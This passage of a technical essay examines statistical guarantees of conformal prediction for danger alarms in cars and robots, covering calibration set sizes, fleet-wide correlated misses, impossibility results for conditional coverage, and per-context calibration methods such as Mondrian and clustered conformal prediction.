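| 93 | 1 | 5% | 18% |
| 600 | 20 | 3% | 12% |
| 600 | 0 | practically none | 52% |

Going from 19 recorded dangers to 59 nearly doubles the false alarms, because all the extra data goes toward raising confidence. With 93 or more, the threshold can let one recorded danger through, and false alarms start to fall. The engineer needs about 600 dangers to have 95% confidence and the same false alarm rate as the 19-danger alarm. An engineer with 600 dangers who uses Hoeffding's inequality must set the threshold above all of them, and the alarm then sounds in about half of all safe situations.

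The claim requires at least 59 calibration examples, and even then the alarm may produce too many false alarms to be usable. If the score perfectly separates safe cases from dangerous ones, the extra caution adds no false alarms.

### What the spread in a driving test means

Luo and colleagues present evidence that users need not worry much about highly correlated failures. They randomly split the Lyft driving data 100 times, recalibrated the alarm each time, and computed the variance of the miss rate across the splits. The variance was 0.0019 at ε = 4% and below 0.003 at all five settings. They took this to mean that miss rates cluster around ε.

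A variance of 0.0019 is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is more than the 4% miss rate. Some of that spread comes from chance variation in the calibration set, and some from testing each alarm on few dangers. The calibration and test splits each held 15% of the scenes, so the test sets probably held about 50 dangers, as the calibration sets did.

The Beta law then predicts a variance close to the one observed (own arithmetic). With 49 calibration dangers, the alarm stays silent for the top two of 50 ranks, and the miss rate varies between calibration sets with a mean of 4% and a variance of 0.00075. Testing on 50 dangers adds another 0.00075, for a total of 0.0015. With 50 calibration dangers, the rule rounds to the top three of 51 ranks and the total is 0.0022. The observed variance of 0.0019 lies between these two totals. At higher settings of ε the prediction is too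 high. At ε = 10% it is at least 0.0035, while the observed variance is 0.0024, which would fit if the test splits held more dangers than assumed.

The variances are therefore about what we would expect when each alarm is calibrated on a few dozen dangers, but they are not reassuring. About half of the spread at the 4% setting would remain even with infinitely large test sets. With 49 calibration dangers and a 4% setting, 9% of manufacturers would install an alarm that misses more than 8% of dangers, twice the intended rate.

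A small test set won't reveal who they are. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting measured coverage with a Clopper-Pearson interval, a range of plausible values calculated from the binomial distribution. For an alarm that misses 2 of 50 test dangers, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0.5% to 13.7% (my calculation).

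### One threshold in many cars

Luo and colleagues concede that their guarantee may be less reassuring for a company with a large fleet than for a driver, because misses can be correlated. They attribute the correlation to the test data, such as successive moments of the same drive, which the method does not control. But misses are also correlated among cars that share a calibration set, even when the dangers they meet are unrelated.

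Let R be the miss rate of the installed threshold. For a given R, the alarm misses both of two unrelated dangers with probability R². When R is unknown, the covariance of the two misses is E[R²] − E[R]², which is the variance of R. Dividing by the variance of a single miss gives a correlation of 1/(n+2) under the Beta law, where n is the number of calibration examples (own derivation). With 19 examples, the correlation is 1/21, or about 5%. Once the alarm has missed one danger, the probability that it misses the next rises from 5% to 9.5%, because the first miss suggests that the threshold has a high miss rate.

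A 5% correlation between two cars' misses is negligible for that pair, but across a whole fleet it causes most of the variation in total misses. Suppose the fleet meets 10,000 dangers and the alarm is expected to miss 500 of them (own arithmetic). If the misses were independent, the standard deviation of the total would be about 22. With one shared threshold set from 19 examples, it is 476, and there is a 14% chance of more than 1,000 misses. Adding cars doesn't help, because they all share the same threshold error. Reducing the spread requires a larger calibration set or separate sets for different parts of the fleet.

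### A PAC-Bayes alternative for robots

Because of this weakness, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) chose a different method. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, they applied Luo and colleagues' approach to a toy problem in which a sensor measures only some of the factors that determine whether a robot fails. The alarms met their 5% target on average over training sets. But the error bars, which show one standard deviation across alarms, extended past the target, so many individual alarms exceeded it.

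Their alternative rests on PAC-Bayes theory. It starts from a probability distribution over neural networks, fixed in advance, and shifts it towards networks that predict failures well in N training environments. With probability 1−η over the training data, the expected error of the shifted distribution is at most its training error plus

√( (KL + ln(2√N/η)) / (2N) ),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution has moved. The training algorithm minimises this whole bound. To make a bad predictor less likely, the engineer lowers η and accepts a slightly larger penalty.

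Farid and colleagues tried this on a drone that flies around obstacles using depth images, with 10,000 simulated environments to choose the starting distribution and 10,000 more to adjust it. The drone's own policy crashed in 25% of environments. The guaranteed upper bound on the failure predictor's error rate was 12.8%, and the measured rate was 10.1%. In a harder setting with hidden obstacles, the bound was 15.4% and the measured rate was 12.5%. These rates count false alarms and missed failures together, though a variant of the bound treats them separately. In 30 flights with a real drone, the predictor missed no crashes. For a robot arm lifting mugs, they used 5,000 environments for each step, and the error rate in simulation also stayed below the bound.

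The method is impractical with only a few dozen examples. With 50 environments and 95% confidence, the penalty is 24 percentage points even if the distribution doesn't move (own arithmetic). Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time may require very large training sets. At that success rate, the policy would crash in about 20 of their 20,000 drone environments.

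They also describe reducing the share of bad alarms in conformal prediction as non-trivial, but it is easy for a single threshold on a finished score. Calibrating on 59 dangers instead of 19 cuts that share from 38% to 5%. PAC-Bayes adds a guarantee for a predictor that is still learning from the same data.

### Two responses to small calibration sets

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. A hospital calibrates a model once, or rarely, and then uses it on many patients. The marginal guarantee would describe the hospital's long-run results only if it recalibrated on a fresh set before each round of use. Kladny and colleagues fear that clinicians who read that the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size will conclude that size doesn't matter.

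Coverage varies between small calibration sets, as one experiment showed with a classifier trained to tell nine types of tissue apart in images from colon samples. The classifier was calibrated for 90% coverage on many separate sets. With 10 examples per set, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. With 200, the histogram showed none below that level. The Beta law predicts 20% and about 1.5% (my calculation), so the experiment agrees closely with existing theory.

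Kladny and colleagues also say that calibration-conditional guarantees become useful only with very large calibration sets. That holds for the usual threshold, which aims at 90% coverage on average and so falls short for nearly half of calibration sets. A more cautious threshold can work with a small set. Using the largest of 29 calibration scores as the threshold gives at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. However, it also makes the prediction sets larger, so the doctor has more candidate diagnoses to consider. Kladny and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that build in this caution, such as PAC confidence sets, from their critique.

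Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose such a threshold for aircraft design. Their models replace slow simulations of airflow or structural stress, and an engineer may want separate error margins for regions of an aircraft that each have little data. They calculate that with 100 calibration examples and a 90% target, about 46% of thresholds have coverage below 90% and about 10% below 86%. They therefore set a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then choose the lowest rank that meets both under the Beta law. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence and 100 examples, this means taking the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st, which raises average coverage from 90% to 95% (own arithmetic).

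The resulting guarantee requires a minimum amount of data, although they describe it as useful regardless of the size of the dataset. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, no finite threshold exists below 59 examples, and for 90% coverage at the same confidence, none exists below 29. An engineer with less data has to lower the coverage or the confidence, as Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest for cases where the intervals are too wide. With 19 examples and 95% confidence, the strongest available guarantee is 85% coverage, which is weak but applies to the specific threshold the engineer will install.

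### Who can rely on the average

The marginal guarantee is still true despite these criticisms, as Kladny and colleagues say. Its average includes the unlucky calibration sets, each weighted by its probability. A confidence guarantee puts no limit on the miss rate in the fraction η of cases where it fails. Taken alone, 95% confidence in a 5% miss rate would allow an average miss rate of up to 9.75%, because the alarm could miss every danger whenever the calibration set was unlucky (own arithmetic). Luo and colleagues consider it an advantage that their guarantee has no such exception.

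They argue that the average guarantee suits individual drivers, most of whom will face at most one collision. The argument is sound for a driver who knows nothing about how the calibration turned out. The probability of a miss, taken over the randomness in both the calibration set and the danger itself, is then at most 5%, whether or not other cars fail at the same time. The average guarantee also suits someone who recalibrates often on fresh data, or an authority that oversees many products with independent calibration sets and cares about the total number of misses.

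A manufacturer that uses one threshold across its fleet is responsible for every resulting miss, and so is a regulator who approves the threshold. Luo and colleagues suggest insurance against the rare case of many failures at once. An insurer can spread that risk across manufacturers who calibrated independently, but not across the cars in one fleet, because they all use the same threshold.

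## Why no method can guarantee coverage in every context

A car's sensors measure speed, load, temperature and water depth as continuous quantities, so the exact situation it faces now has almost certainly never occurred before. Pointwise conditional coverage would guarantee 95% coverage in every such situation. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) both prove that a method can provide this guarantee for every possible distribution only by returning useless prediction sets.

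### Infinitely long intervals

A non-atom is an input value that has probability zero on its own, such as any exact speed when speed varies continuously. If a method has pointwise coverage of 1−α for every distribution, then by Vovk's Proposition 4, its prediction set for a numerical outcome has infinite length with probability at least 1−α at almost every non-atom. The set's expected length there is therefore also infinite.

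For classification, the prediction set at such an x contains each possible label with probability at least 1−α, even if that label is implausible. If a warning system that sounds whenever its set contains "dangerous" had a 5% miss rate in every exact situation, it would sound at least 95% of the time on an empty road in sunshine, which is no better than an alarm that sounds at random 95% of the time.

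The theorem holds for any sample size and any model, so neither more data nor a better model helps. Its bound is also the best possible, because a method can achieve pointwise coverage of 1−α by ignoring the data and returning the set of all outcomes with probability 1−α and the empty set otherwise.

### Changing the distribution where nobody looks

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof. The example below applies it to braking, with stopping distances between 0 and 100 metres and a 5% miss rate.

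1. Pick one exact speed, say 13 metres per second. Under the real distribution, stopping distances at that speed cluster around 16 metres.
2. Invent a second distribution that differs from the real one only at exactly 13 metres per second, where every distance from 0 to 100 metres is equally likely.
3. A calibration set from either distribution contains a run at exactly 13 metres per second with probability zero. The two distributions therefore produce the same calibration sets with the same probabilities, and the method treats a new run at 13 metres per second the same way under both.
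4. Under the invented distribution, the method must still cover the outcome 95% of the time. Since all distances are equally likely, its prediction set must fill at least 95 of the 100 metres on average.
5. The set must therefore be just as long under the real distribution, where an interval of a few metres would have been enough.

If the outcome has no upper limit, the same argument works for a range of any size, so the expected length of the prediction set is infinite.

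This version requires coverage at every x. The usual definition requires it only at almost every x, so a method could fail at a single speed and still satisfy it. Vovk therefore changes the distribution in a small region that has positive probability. If the region contains one drive in a million, a calibration set of 1,000 drives contains no drives from it 99.9% of the time (own arithmetic), so the method behaves almost the same there under both distributions. Shrinking the region makes the difference in behavior as small as the proof requires.

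A method is no longer distribution-free if it assumes that stopping distances don't become random in a narrow range of speeds around 13 metres per second. The assumption is reasonable, but it can fail, since tyres lose grip abruptly once the water is deep enough for the speed. Barber and colleagues attribute the impossibility to this kind of discontinuity, which no finite sample can rule out without a smoothness assumption.

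### Contexts that repeat

The proof fails if the situation x has positive probability, because the calibration set may then contain examples of it. Vovk points out that a method can calibrate only on examples with that x. The resulting prediction sets can be narrow if x occurs often enough.

This works for a system whose inputs fall into a few categories, but each added yes/no attribute, such as wet or dry, doubles the number of categories. Ten attributes define 1,024. A 5% miss rate requires at least 19 calibration examples per category, or 19,456 in total even if they are spread perfectly evenly (own arithmetic). Vovk advises keeping the typical category from falling much below 100 examples, which would bring the total to about 100,000.

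A discrete context that is rare relative to the sample size poses nearly the same problem as an exact speed. Suppose a context has a share of 0.1% and the calibration set has 1,000 independent examples (own derivation). With probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, none of them comes from that context, so the method has no information about outcomes there. Averaged over calibration sets, the method may miss at most 5% of outcomes in the context. Even if all the misses occur with calibration sets that lack the context, it can miss at most 5%/37%, or 14%, of outcomes in those cases. Its prediction set must then contain, on average, at least 86% of any range of outcomes, however wide, so its expected length is again infinite. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) also extends Vovk's theorem with discrete environments in mind.

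### Protecting every context above a minimum share

Since rare contexts are the problem, one compromise is to require coverage only in contexts that make up at least a fraction p of cases. An engineer can achieve this crudely by running standard conformal prediction at a miss rate of αp.

Barber and colleagues also describe a family of variations on this crude solution. For any c between 0 and 1, run a method at the even stricter miss rate cαp, then replace its answer with the empty set at random, keeping the answer with probability (1−α)/(1−cα). Coverage in each protected context is then at least

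(1−α)/(1−cα) × (1−cα) = 1−α.

Setting c = 1 gives the crude solution, and c = 0 gives the method that returns either everything or nothing.

Their Theorem 2 rules out anything substantially better. Let L(1−a) be the smallest average length that prediction sets with coverage 1−a could have if the engineer knew the distribution exactly. If the inputs are continuous, any method that protects all contexts of share p or more for every distribution satisfies

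average length ≥ the minimum over c of (1−α)/(1−cα) × L(1−cαp).

The right-hand side is the length that the crude solution or one of its variations would achieve if the distribution were known exactly. Barber and colleagues note that the ordinary method comes close to this length when data are plentiful and the model is accurate.

The table shows the effect on interval width at α = 5% when the errors have the same distribution in every situation (own calculation). Half-widths are in standard deviations of the error. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails than the Gaussian, so large errors are more common. In all these cases the minimum lies at c = 1, so the bound is the length of the crude interval.

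| Contexts protected | Miss rate to run at | Half-width, Gaussian | Half-width, Laplace | Smallest calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, average only | 5% | 1.96 | 2.12 | 19 |
| All with share ≥ 10% | 0.5% | 2.81 | 3.75 | 199 |
| All with share ≥ 1% | 0.05% | 3.48 | 5.37 | 1,999 |

With Gaussian errors, guaranteeing coverage for every subset that makes up a tenth of all drives (p = 10%) makes the intervals 43% wider, and doing so for every subset that makes up a hundredth (p = 1%) makes them 78% wider. An engineer might accept that. The increase is larger when the errors have heavier tails. With Laplace errors, the intervals for p = 1% are two and a half times as wide as the ordinary ones.

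For robots, the last column is the bigger obstacle. The crude solution also works for an alarm calibrated only on dangerous situations, where p is the context's share of all dangerous situations. With 30 of them recorded, the alarm can guarantee a miss rate of 3.2% at best, so it can guarantee a 5% target only in contexts that contain at least 65% of all dangerous situations (own arithmetic). The guarantee would cover rain, for example, only if at least 65% of dangerous situations occurred in rain.

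### Why a cleverer method does not help

The guarantee has to hold for every context, including sets of situations that nobody would think of as a group. For example, the calibration set and the future drives might both be drawn at random from a pool of a billion recorded drives. Because speed, load and temperature vary continuously, each drive in the pool has its own exact combination of them, and any list of these combinations counts as a context. One such list contains exactly the drives whose stopping distances turned out to be unusual, so a context defined only by situations can still select drives by their outcomes.

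If those drives make up at least a share p of the pool, the method must cover 95% of them too. Because a thousand drives from such a large pool look just like a thousand from the original distribution, the method must also cover 95% of such drives under the original distribution. Barber and colleagues prove this as a lemma, which extends the guarantee from sets of situations to sets of situation-and-outcome pairs.

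The rest is simple if the calibration set is so large that the prediction sets no longer vary (own simplification of their proof). Collect all the pairs that the method misses, and let m be their share of all drives. If m were at least p, this collection would be large enough to earn protection, yet the method covers none of it, which is a contradiction. So m is below p. Now add covered drives to the collection until its share is exactly p. The miss rate within it is m/p, which the guarantee limits to α, and so

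m ≤ αp.

Any method that guarantees coverage in every context of share p therefore has an overall miss rate of at most αp. When the prediction sets depend on the calibration data or on a random draw, the full proof gives the slightly weaker bound with c.

### Restricting the family of contexts

Few people need a guarantee for a billion-entry list of unusual drives. Barber and colleagues therefore ask what happens if the guarantee has to hold only for contexts that belong to a chosen family, such as groups of similar patients, and make up at least a share p of cases.

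The answer depends on how flexible the family of contexts is, as measured by its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A family shatters a set of points if, for every subset of those points, some context in the family contains that subset and none of the other points in the set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family can shatter.

The family of all temperature ranges, such as "between −2 and 3 degrees", has VC dimension 2. Given two different temperatures, some range contains both, some range contains only the colder, some only the warmer, and some neither. With three temperatures, no range contains the coldest and the warmest but leaves out the middle one. When a situation is described by d numbers, the family of all balls has VC dimension d + 1, where a ball is the set of situations within some distance of a central one. The family of all half-spaces also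 has VC dimension d + 1. A half-space is the set of situations on one side of a flat boundary, such as those where "speed plus twice the water depth exceeds a limit". The family of all possible sets of situations has infinite VC dimension.

Theorem 4 covers families that are too flexible for the amount of data. If a family can shatter almost every set of 2n + 2 points, where n is the number of examples, a method that protects it for all exchangeable data is subject to the same lower bound as in Theorem 2, so restricting the contexts to that family gains nothing. The 2n + 2 comes from the pool argument. Exchangeable data can be drawn from a pool without replacement, so a pool of n + 1 ordinary and n + 1 unusual drives is large enough, and the family only has to pick out the unusual ones. If the guarantee must hold only for independent draws, the pool must be large enough to make repeated draws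 unlikely, and Barber and colleagues can prove the result only for VC dimensions far above n².

For balls and half-spaces, Theorem 4 applies when the input has at least 2n + 1 numbers. A small camera image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000, so calibration sets of up to 4,999 images would be too small to guarantee coverage among "all images similar to this one" with smaller prediction sets than the crude method gives (own arithmetic). The theorem assumes that inputs vary freely in all 10,000 directions, which real images don't, so summarizing each image in a few numbers may make smaller sets possible. For inputs described by speed, load and temperature, balls have a VC dimension of only 4, so Theorem 4 never applies.

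### A threshold for the worst context

When the family is simple enough, a modified recipe does better than the crude solution. For a new situation x, it goes through all contexts in the family that contain x and enough calibration examples. It computes a separate threshold from the examples in each of these contexts, at a miss rate of α − 1/n, and uses the largest. "Enough" means at least

pn × (1 − √(2 ln(n)/(pn))),

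which is a little less than the number expected in a context of share p. A context that is common enough to deserve protection therefore fails this test with probability at most 1/n, and the stricter miss rate makes up for that. Barber and colleagues prove, as Theorem 3, that the guarantee holds for any family whatsoever.

Their Theorem 5 concerns the width of the intervals. If the VC dimension is small compared with pn/log²(n), the interval is close to the one the same procedure would give if the true error distribution in every context were known. When errors have the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution everywhere and the model is accurate, this is nearly the shortest valid interval. With Gaussian errors and enough data, its half-width approaches 1.96 standard deviations, instead of the 2.81 needed to guarantee coverage in every conceivable context with a 10% share.

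Theorem 5 can't be used to plan the size of a calibration set because it contains constants that Barber and colleagues leave unspecified. If the constant that governs the error in α were 1, keeping α within one percentage point of its target for balls in three dimensions, with p = 10%, would take about 140 million examples (own arithmetic). The true requirement may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

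The recipe gives a more useful minimum sample size. The family of all balls has contexts around x with every possible number of calibration examples, so even the smallest contexts that pass the test must yield a finite threshold. At α = 5%, this takes about 420 examples for p = 10% and about 4,700 for p = 1% (own arithmetic), more than twice what the crude solution needs. An engineer who wants to protect all balls and has only a few hundred examples is better off with the crude solution, although the modified recipe gives shorter intervals with enough examples.

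Computing the largest threshold over a rich family may also be difficult, and Barber and colleagues leave efficient algorithms as an open question. A family whose VC dimension is about half the sample size is too simple for Theorem 4 and too flexible for Theorem 5, so neither theorem shows whether a method can improve on the crude solution for such a family.

### What remains possible

Each theorem applies only when the guarantee must hold for all distributions and for a very large collection of contexts. Relaxing either requirement can make useful prediction sets possible.

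One option is to assume a model of the data. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of the textbook prediction interval for linear regression, which has exact coverage at every x if the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus Gaussian noise of constant spread. With two coefficients to estimate, three braking runs at different speeds are enough for a finite, though very wide, interval (own arithmetic). Under this model, runs at 10 and 20 metres per second provide information about braking at 13, which the impossibility proof rules out when no model is assumed. But if the engineer estimated the spread on dry roads and rain doubles it, a nominal 95% interval covers only about 67% of rainy runs (own arithmetic).

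Smoothness is a weaker assumption. It means that similar inputs have similar outcome distributions. Lei and Wasserman use it to approach pointwise coverage as the sample grows, and their marginal guarantee still holds for any distribution and sample size.

Another option is to relax the requirement of coverage at every point. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) bounds the average distance between pointwise coverage and its target. Part of the bound shrinks roughly as the inverse cube root of the sample size, but the rest depends on how well the chosen class of models can represent the true threshold at each x, and more data doesn't reduce it. Like marginal coverage, an average can also hide a large shortfall in a rare situation.

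*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) surveys related work that replaces pointwise coverage with weighted averages. The engineer chooses weights h(x), and the weighted average of coverage errors must be zero. For example, a weight of 1 in rain and 0 elsewhere requires correct coverage in rain. Requiring a zero average for every possible h would be equivalent to requiring pointwise coverage, which is impossible to guarantee, so the engineer has to choose a limited set of weights.

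The simplest choice is a short list of named contexts. Rain, night and motorway driving each have positive probability, so examples of them recur, and Lei and Wasserman observe that such repeated observations make a finite-sample guarantee possible. The impossibility theorems do not apply to such a list, but the engineer needs enough calibration examples from each context.

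## Calibrating each weather condition separately

An engineer who wants a guaranteed miss rate in rain can calibrate on rainy examples alone. Mondrian conformal prediction does this for every context on a list, in three steps.

1. Write down a rule that assigns each example to exactly one context, such as "dry" or "wet".
2. Sort the calibration set by context and compute a threshold for each context from its own scores, using the usual rank formula.
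3. For a new situation, determine the context and apply the matching threshold.

*Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, credits the method to Vovk and colleagues and says it was named after Piet Mondrian, the Dutch painter who divided his canvases into rectangles.

Suppose the even-numbered of the nine earlier braking runs took place on wet roads, and the target miss rate is 20% (own arithmetic).

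| Calibration runs | Number | Rank used | Threshold | Interval when the model predicts 16.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 8th | 2.1 m | 13.9 to 18.1 m |
| Dry | 5 | 5th | 1.0 m | 15.0 to 17.0 m |
| Wet | 4 | 4th | 3.2 m | 12.8 to 19.2 m |

Separate calibration shrinks the dry interval by half and widens the wet one by half. Each threshold is now the largest score in its context, so a single unusual run determines it. A 10% miss rate requires at least nine runs. The pooled data has exactly nine, but neither context has that many, so both separate thresholds become infinite.

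Given the list of which of the n + 1 examples belong to the context, the examples on it are exchangeable, because shuffling them among themselves changes neither the list nor the joint distribution. If the list includes the new example, the rank argument shows that the new score exceeds the context's threshold with probability at most α. Averaging over all such lists preserves this bound.

The contexts need to share only the trained model. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) notes that each may have its own nonconformity score, or even its own conformal algorithm. Vovk notes that an engineer may also want a different miss rate in each. A warning system could therefore use a forecast with longer braking distances in rain, and a lower target miss rate on motorways than in car parks.

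### Six dangers in the rain

For a warning system, the group that matters is dangerous situations in rain. Suppose a manufacturer has recorded 60 dangerous situations, 10% of them in rain. All 60 together are enough for 95% confidence in a 5% miss rate, but only six are in rain, and a 5% guarantee in rain needs 19. These figures are my own arithmetic.

With six examples the rain threshold is infinite, so the alarm sounds in every rainy situation. Randomising helps a little. If the alarm uses the largest of the six scores as its threshold 35% of the time and sounds regardless the rest of the time, it misses 0.35/7, or 5%, of rainy dangers. It then sounds in at least 65% of safe rainy situations, the minimum under the rank bound in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. The manufacturer could instead promise a higher miss rate in rain of 1/7, or 14%, which six examples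 support without forcing any false alarms.

The manufacturer must record 190 dangers to expect 19 in rain, and 590 to expect 59, which is enough for 95% confidence in one installed threshold. Because the number in rain varies by chance, it must record about 265 dangers for a 95% chance of getting at least 19 in rain, and about 715 for the same chance of getting at least 59.

These totals are hardly better than the 199 dangers needed by the crude solution, which protects every context with a share of at least 10% by using one stricter threshold for all weather. Separate calibration does reduce false alarms, though. With 199 dangers, the crude alarm must sound for anything that looks no safer than the safest-looking danger on record, whatever the weather. With separate thresholds, only the rain alarm needs such a strict threshold, and it is set by the safest-looking of about 20 rainy dangers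 rather than of all 199. The dry alarm has about 179 examples and can be set to miss eight of them.

### Rain, at night, on a motorway

Combining two kinds of weather, two of light and three of road gives twelve contexts. If dangers were spread evenly across them, 228 would provide 19 for each, but the rarest combination usually determines how many are needed in total. The table assumes that 10% of dangers happen in rain, 25% at night and 20% on motorways, independently of one another (own arithmetic).

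| Context | Share of dangers | Expected among 60 | Total to expect 19 | Total to expect 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 10% | 6 | 190 | 590 |
| Rain at night | 2.5% | 1.5 | 760 | 2,360 |
| Rain at night on a motorway | 0.5% | 0.3 | 3,800 | 11,800 |

*Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (Zhou and Sesia, 2024) describes the same problem for patients grouped by race, sex and age.

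Crossing the conditions is necessary only if the guarantee must hold in each combination. An engineer who needs coverage in rain and coverage at night, but no separate guarantee for rainy nights, can calibrate separately on all rainy dangers and all night-time ones, then apply the higher threshold on a rainy night. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) handles overlapping groups this way. Both guarantees still hold because a higher threshold can only add alarms. The 190 dangers that provide 19 rainy ones also provide about 48 at night. Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, warn that the rule may be overly conservative when some groups are much noisier than others.

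### Ten contexts that must all hold

Setting a separate threshold for each context also gives each one a separate chance of an unlucky calibration set. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applies the Beta law to each class of a classifier and notes that, with any one calibration set, coverage may be poor in a substantial fraction of classes.

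Suppose a manufacturer calibrates its alarm in ten contexts with 19 independent dangers each (own arithmetic). Each threshold has a 38% chance of missing more than 5% of dangers, and the chance that all ten keep to 5% is below 1%. With 59 dangers per context it is 61%. For 95% confidence in all ten at once, the manufacturer can divide the allowed failure probability among them, as Deng and colleagues do, which leaves 0.5% for each. If the alarm misses none of the calibration examples, the requirement is

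0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.005, or n ≥ 104.

The total is 1,040 dangerous examples if they are spread evenly across contexts, and 10,400 if the rarest context accounts for 1% of them. The number needed per context grows slowly as contexts are added, reaching 149 for a hundred contexts, but the total grows much faster because each context needs its own examples.

### Collecting rainy dangers on purpose

A manufacturer can collect 59 dangers in the rain by sending its test cars out only when it rains, rather than waiting for 590 dangers in all weather. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* notes that the guarantee requires exchangeability only within each context, so the share of rain in the log doesn't have to match its share on the road.

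The dangers recorded in rain must still resemble those the cars will meet in rain after deployment, so a threshold calibrated only in downpours has no coverage guarantee in ordinary drizzle. If rain is overrepresented in the log, a single threshold computed from the whole log without adjustment would also be calibrated to a mix of weather that the cars won't encounter.

### Merging contexts

The manufacturer can also get enough examples by using broader contexts. If rain accounts for 10% of dangers, fog for 3% and snow for 2%, a merged "bad weather" context accounts for 15%. The manufacturer can then expect 19 examples after recording 127 dangers, instead of the 950 needed for snow alone.

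Merging rain, fog and snow into one context leaves a guarantee only for bad weather as a whole. If a condition accounts for a share p of the dangers in that context, its miss rate can be as high as α/p. An alarm that misses 5% of bad-weather dangers may therefore miss up to 7.5% of those in rain, 25% of those in fog and 37.5% of those in snow. The actual rates depend on how much the scores differ between conditions, which the merged calibration doesn't measure.

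*Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) keeps the contexts separate but guarantees only a weighted average of their coverage rates. The engineer chooses the weights, so snow can count as much as dry weather although it is rarer. The guaranteed average falls short of 1 − α by at most the largest ratio of a context's weight to its number of calibration examples. With ten equally weighted contexts and at least six examples in each, the shortfall is at most 0.1/6, or about 1.7 percentage points (own arithmetic). Six examples per context is far fewer than 19, but an average miss rate of 5% over ten contexts still allows a 50% miss rate in one of them.

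### Clustering contexts with similar scores

Merging contexts does no harm when they have the same score distribution. Ding and colleagues look for such contexts in the data with a method called clustered conformal prediction. Their contexts are the classes of an image classifier.

1. Split the calibration set at random into one part for clustering and one for calibration.
2. In the clustering part, describe each class by a few quantiles of its scores, from the median up to the 1 − α quantile.
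3. Group classes with similar quantiles, using the standard k-means algorithm.
4. In the calibration part, compute one threshold per cluster. Classes with too few examples to be placed get the pooled threshold.

The guarantee holds for the cluster as a whole, and extends to each class only if the scores of all classes in the cluster are exchangeable. If the scores are similar but not exchangeable, coverage in a class can fall below the target by up to ε, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in the cluster.

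Ding and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on four image datasets with a 90% coverage target. Pooled calibration on 50,000 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, gave 89.8% coverage overall, but 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos. The next table shows their ImageNet results using one minus the model's probability as the score. The gap is the average distance between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points, and the size is the average number of labels in a prediction set.

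| Examples per class | Pooled: gap, size | Separate: gap, size | Clustered: gap, size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2, 1.9 | 7.7, 354 | 4.9, 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2, 1.9 | 5.4, 23.0 | 3.9, 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3, 1.9 | 3.4, 5.1 | 3.1, 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2, 1.9 | 2.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.7 |

Separate calibration does badly with an average of ten examples per class because many classes have fewer than the minimum of nine and are included in every prediction set. When class sizes are unequal, the problem persists with more data. On iNaturalist, a dataset of plants and animals with some very rare classes, separate calibration with an average of 50 examples per class still produced prediction sets averaging 149 of the 663 labels, compared with 3.7 for clustering. Ding and colleagues recommend pooling when most classes have fewer than about ten examples, clustering at around 20 to 75, and separate calibration once even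 the rarest class has about 100. They caution that these boundaries depend on the data and the score.

They suggest extending the method to groups defined by the input, which would include weather, but a manufacturer with ten weather contexts would gain little. The method places a class in a cluster only if the clustering part of the data contains enough of its examples, at least 19 for a 5% miss rate. With six dangers, rain would therefore get the pooled threshold and no guarantee of its own. The default settings were designed for hundreds of classes, and with ten classes they reserve only 12% of the data for clustering. A context would then need about 160 dangers to be placed in a cluster, but the manufacturer could calibrate it directly with 59 (own arithmetic).

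Checking that two contexts are similar also takes many examples. Estimating one context's whole score distribution to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 examples by the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, the standard bound for this purpose (own arithmetic). An alternative is to merge contexts using knowledge from outside the data. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) compares clustering by scores with merging along a known hierarchy of classes. It finds score clusters better suited to conformal prediction and the hierarchy more informative about the underlying process. An engineer can merge sleet with snow on physical grounds without any data, but then has no bound on ε.

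More recent work changes the model instead. In *Class Adaptive Conformal Training*, Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) observe that separate calibration often gives rare classes overly conservative sets. They train the classifier with a penalty on large prediction sets and learn a separate weight for each class. In their experiments, this produced smaller sets than earlier training methods while maintaining coverage. For a warning system, a better score would reduce false alarms in rain once there are enough examples of danger in rain, but the minimum of 19 would stay the same.

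### When the car misreads the weather

A car applies the rain threshold when its sensor reports rain, and the sensor can be wrong. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that calibrating separately for each outcome label, when the labels are imperfect, guarantees coverage for the recorded labels, which may differ from the true ones. The same proof applies to weather conditions, so the guarantee holds among situations the system labels as rain, provided the same system labelled the calibration examples. If engineers sort the calibration set using weather-station records but the car relies on its own sensor, the two "rain" groups differ, and the guarantee no longer holds even for situations the car labels as rain.

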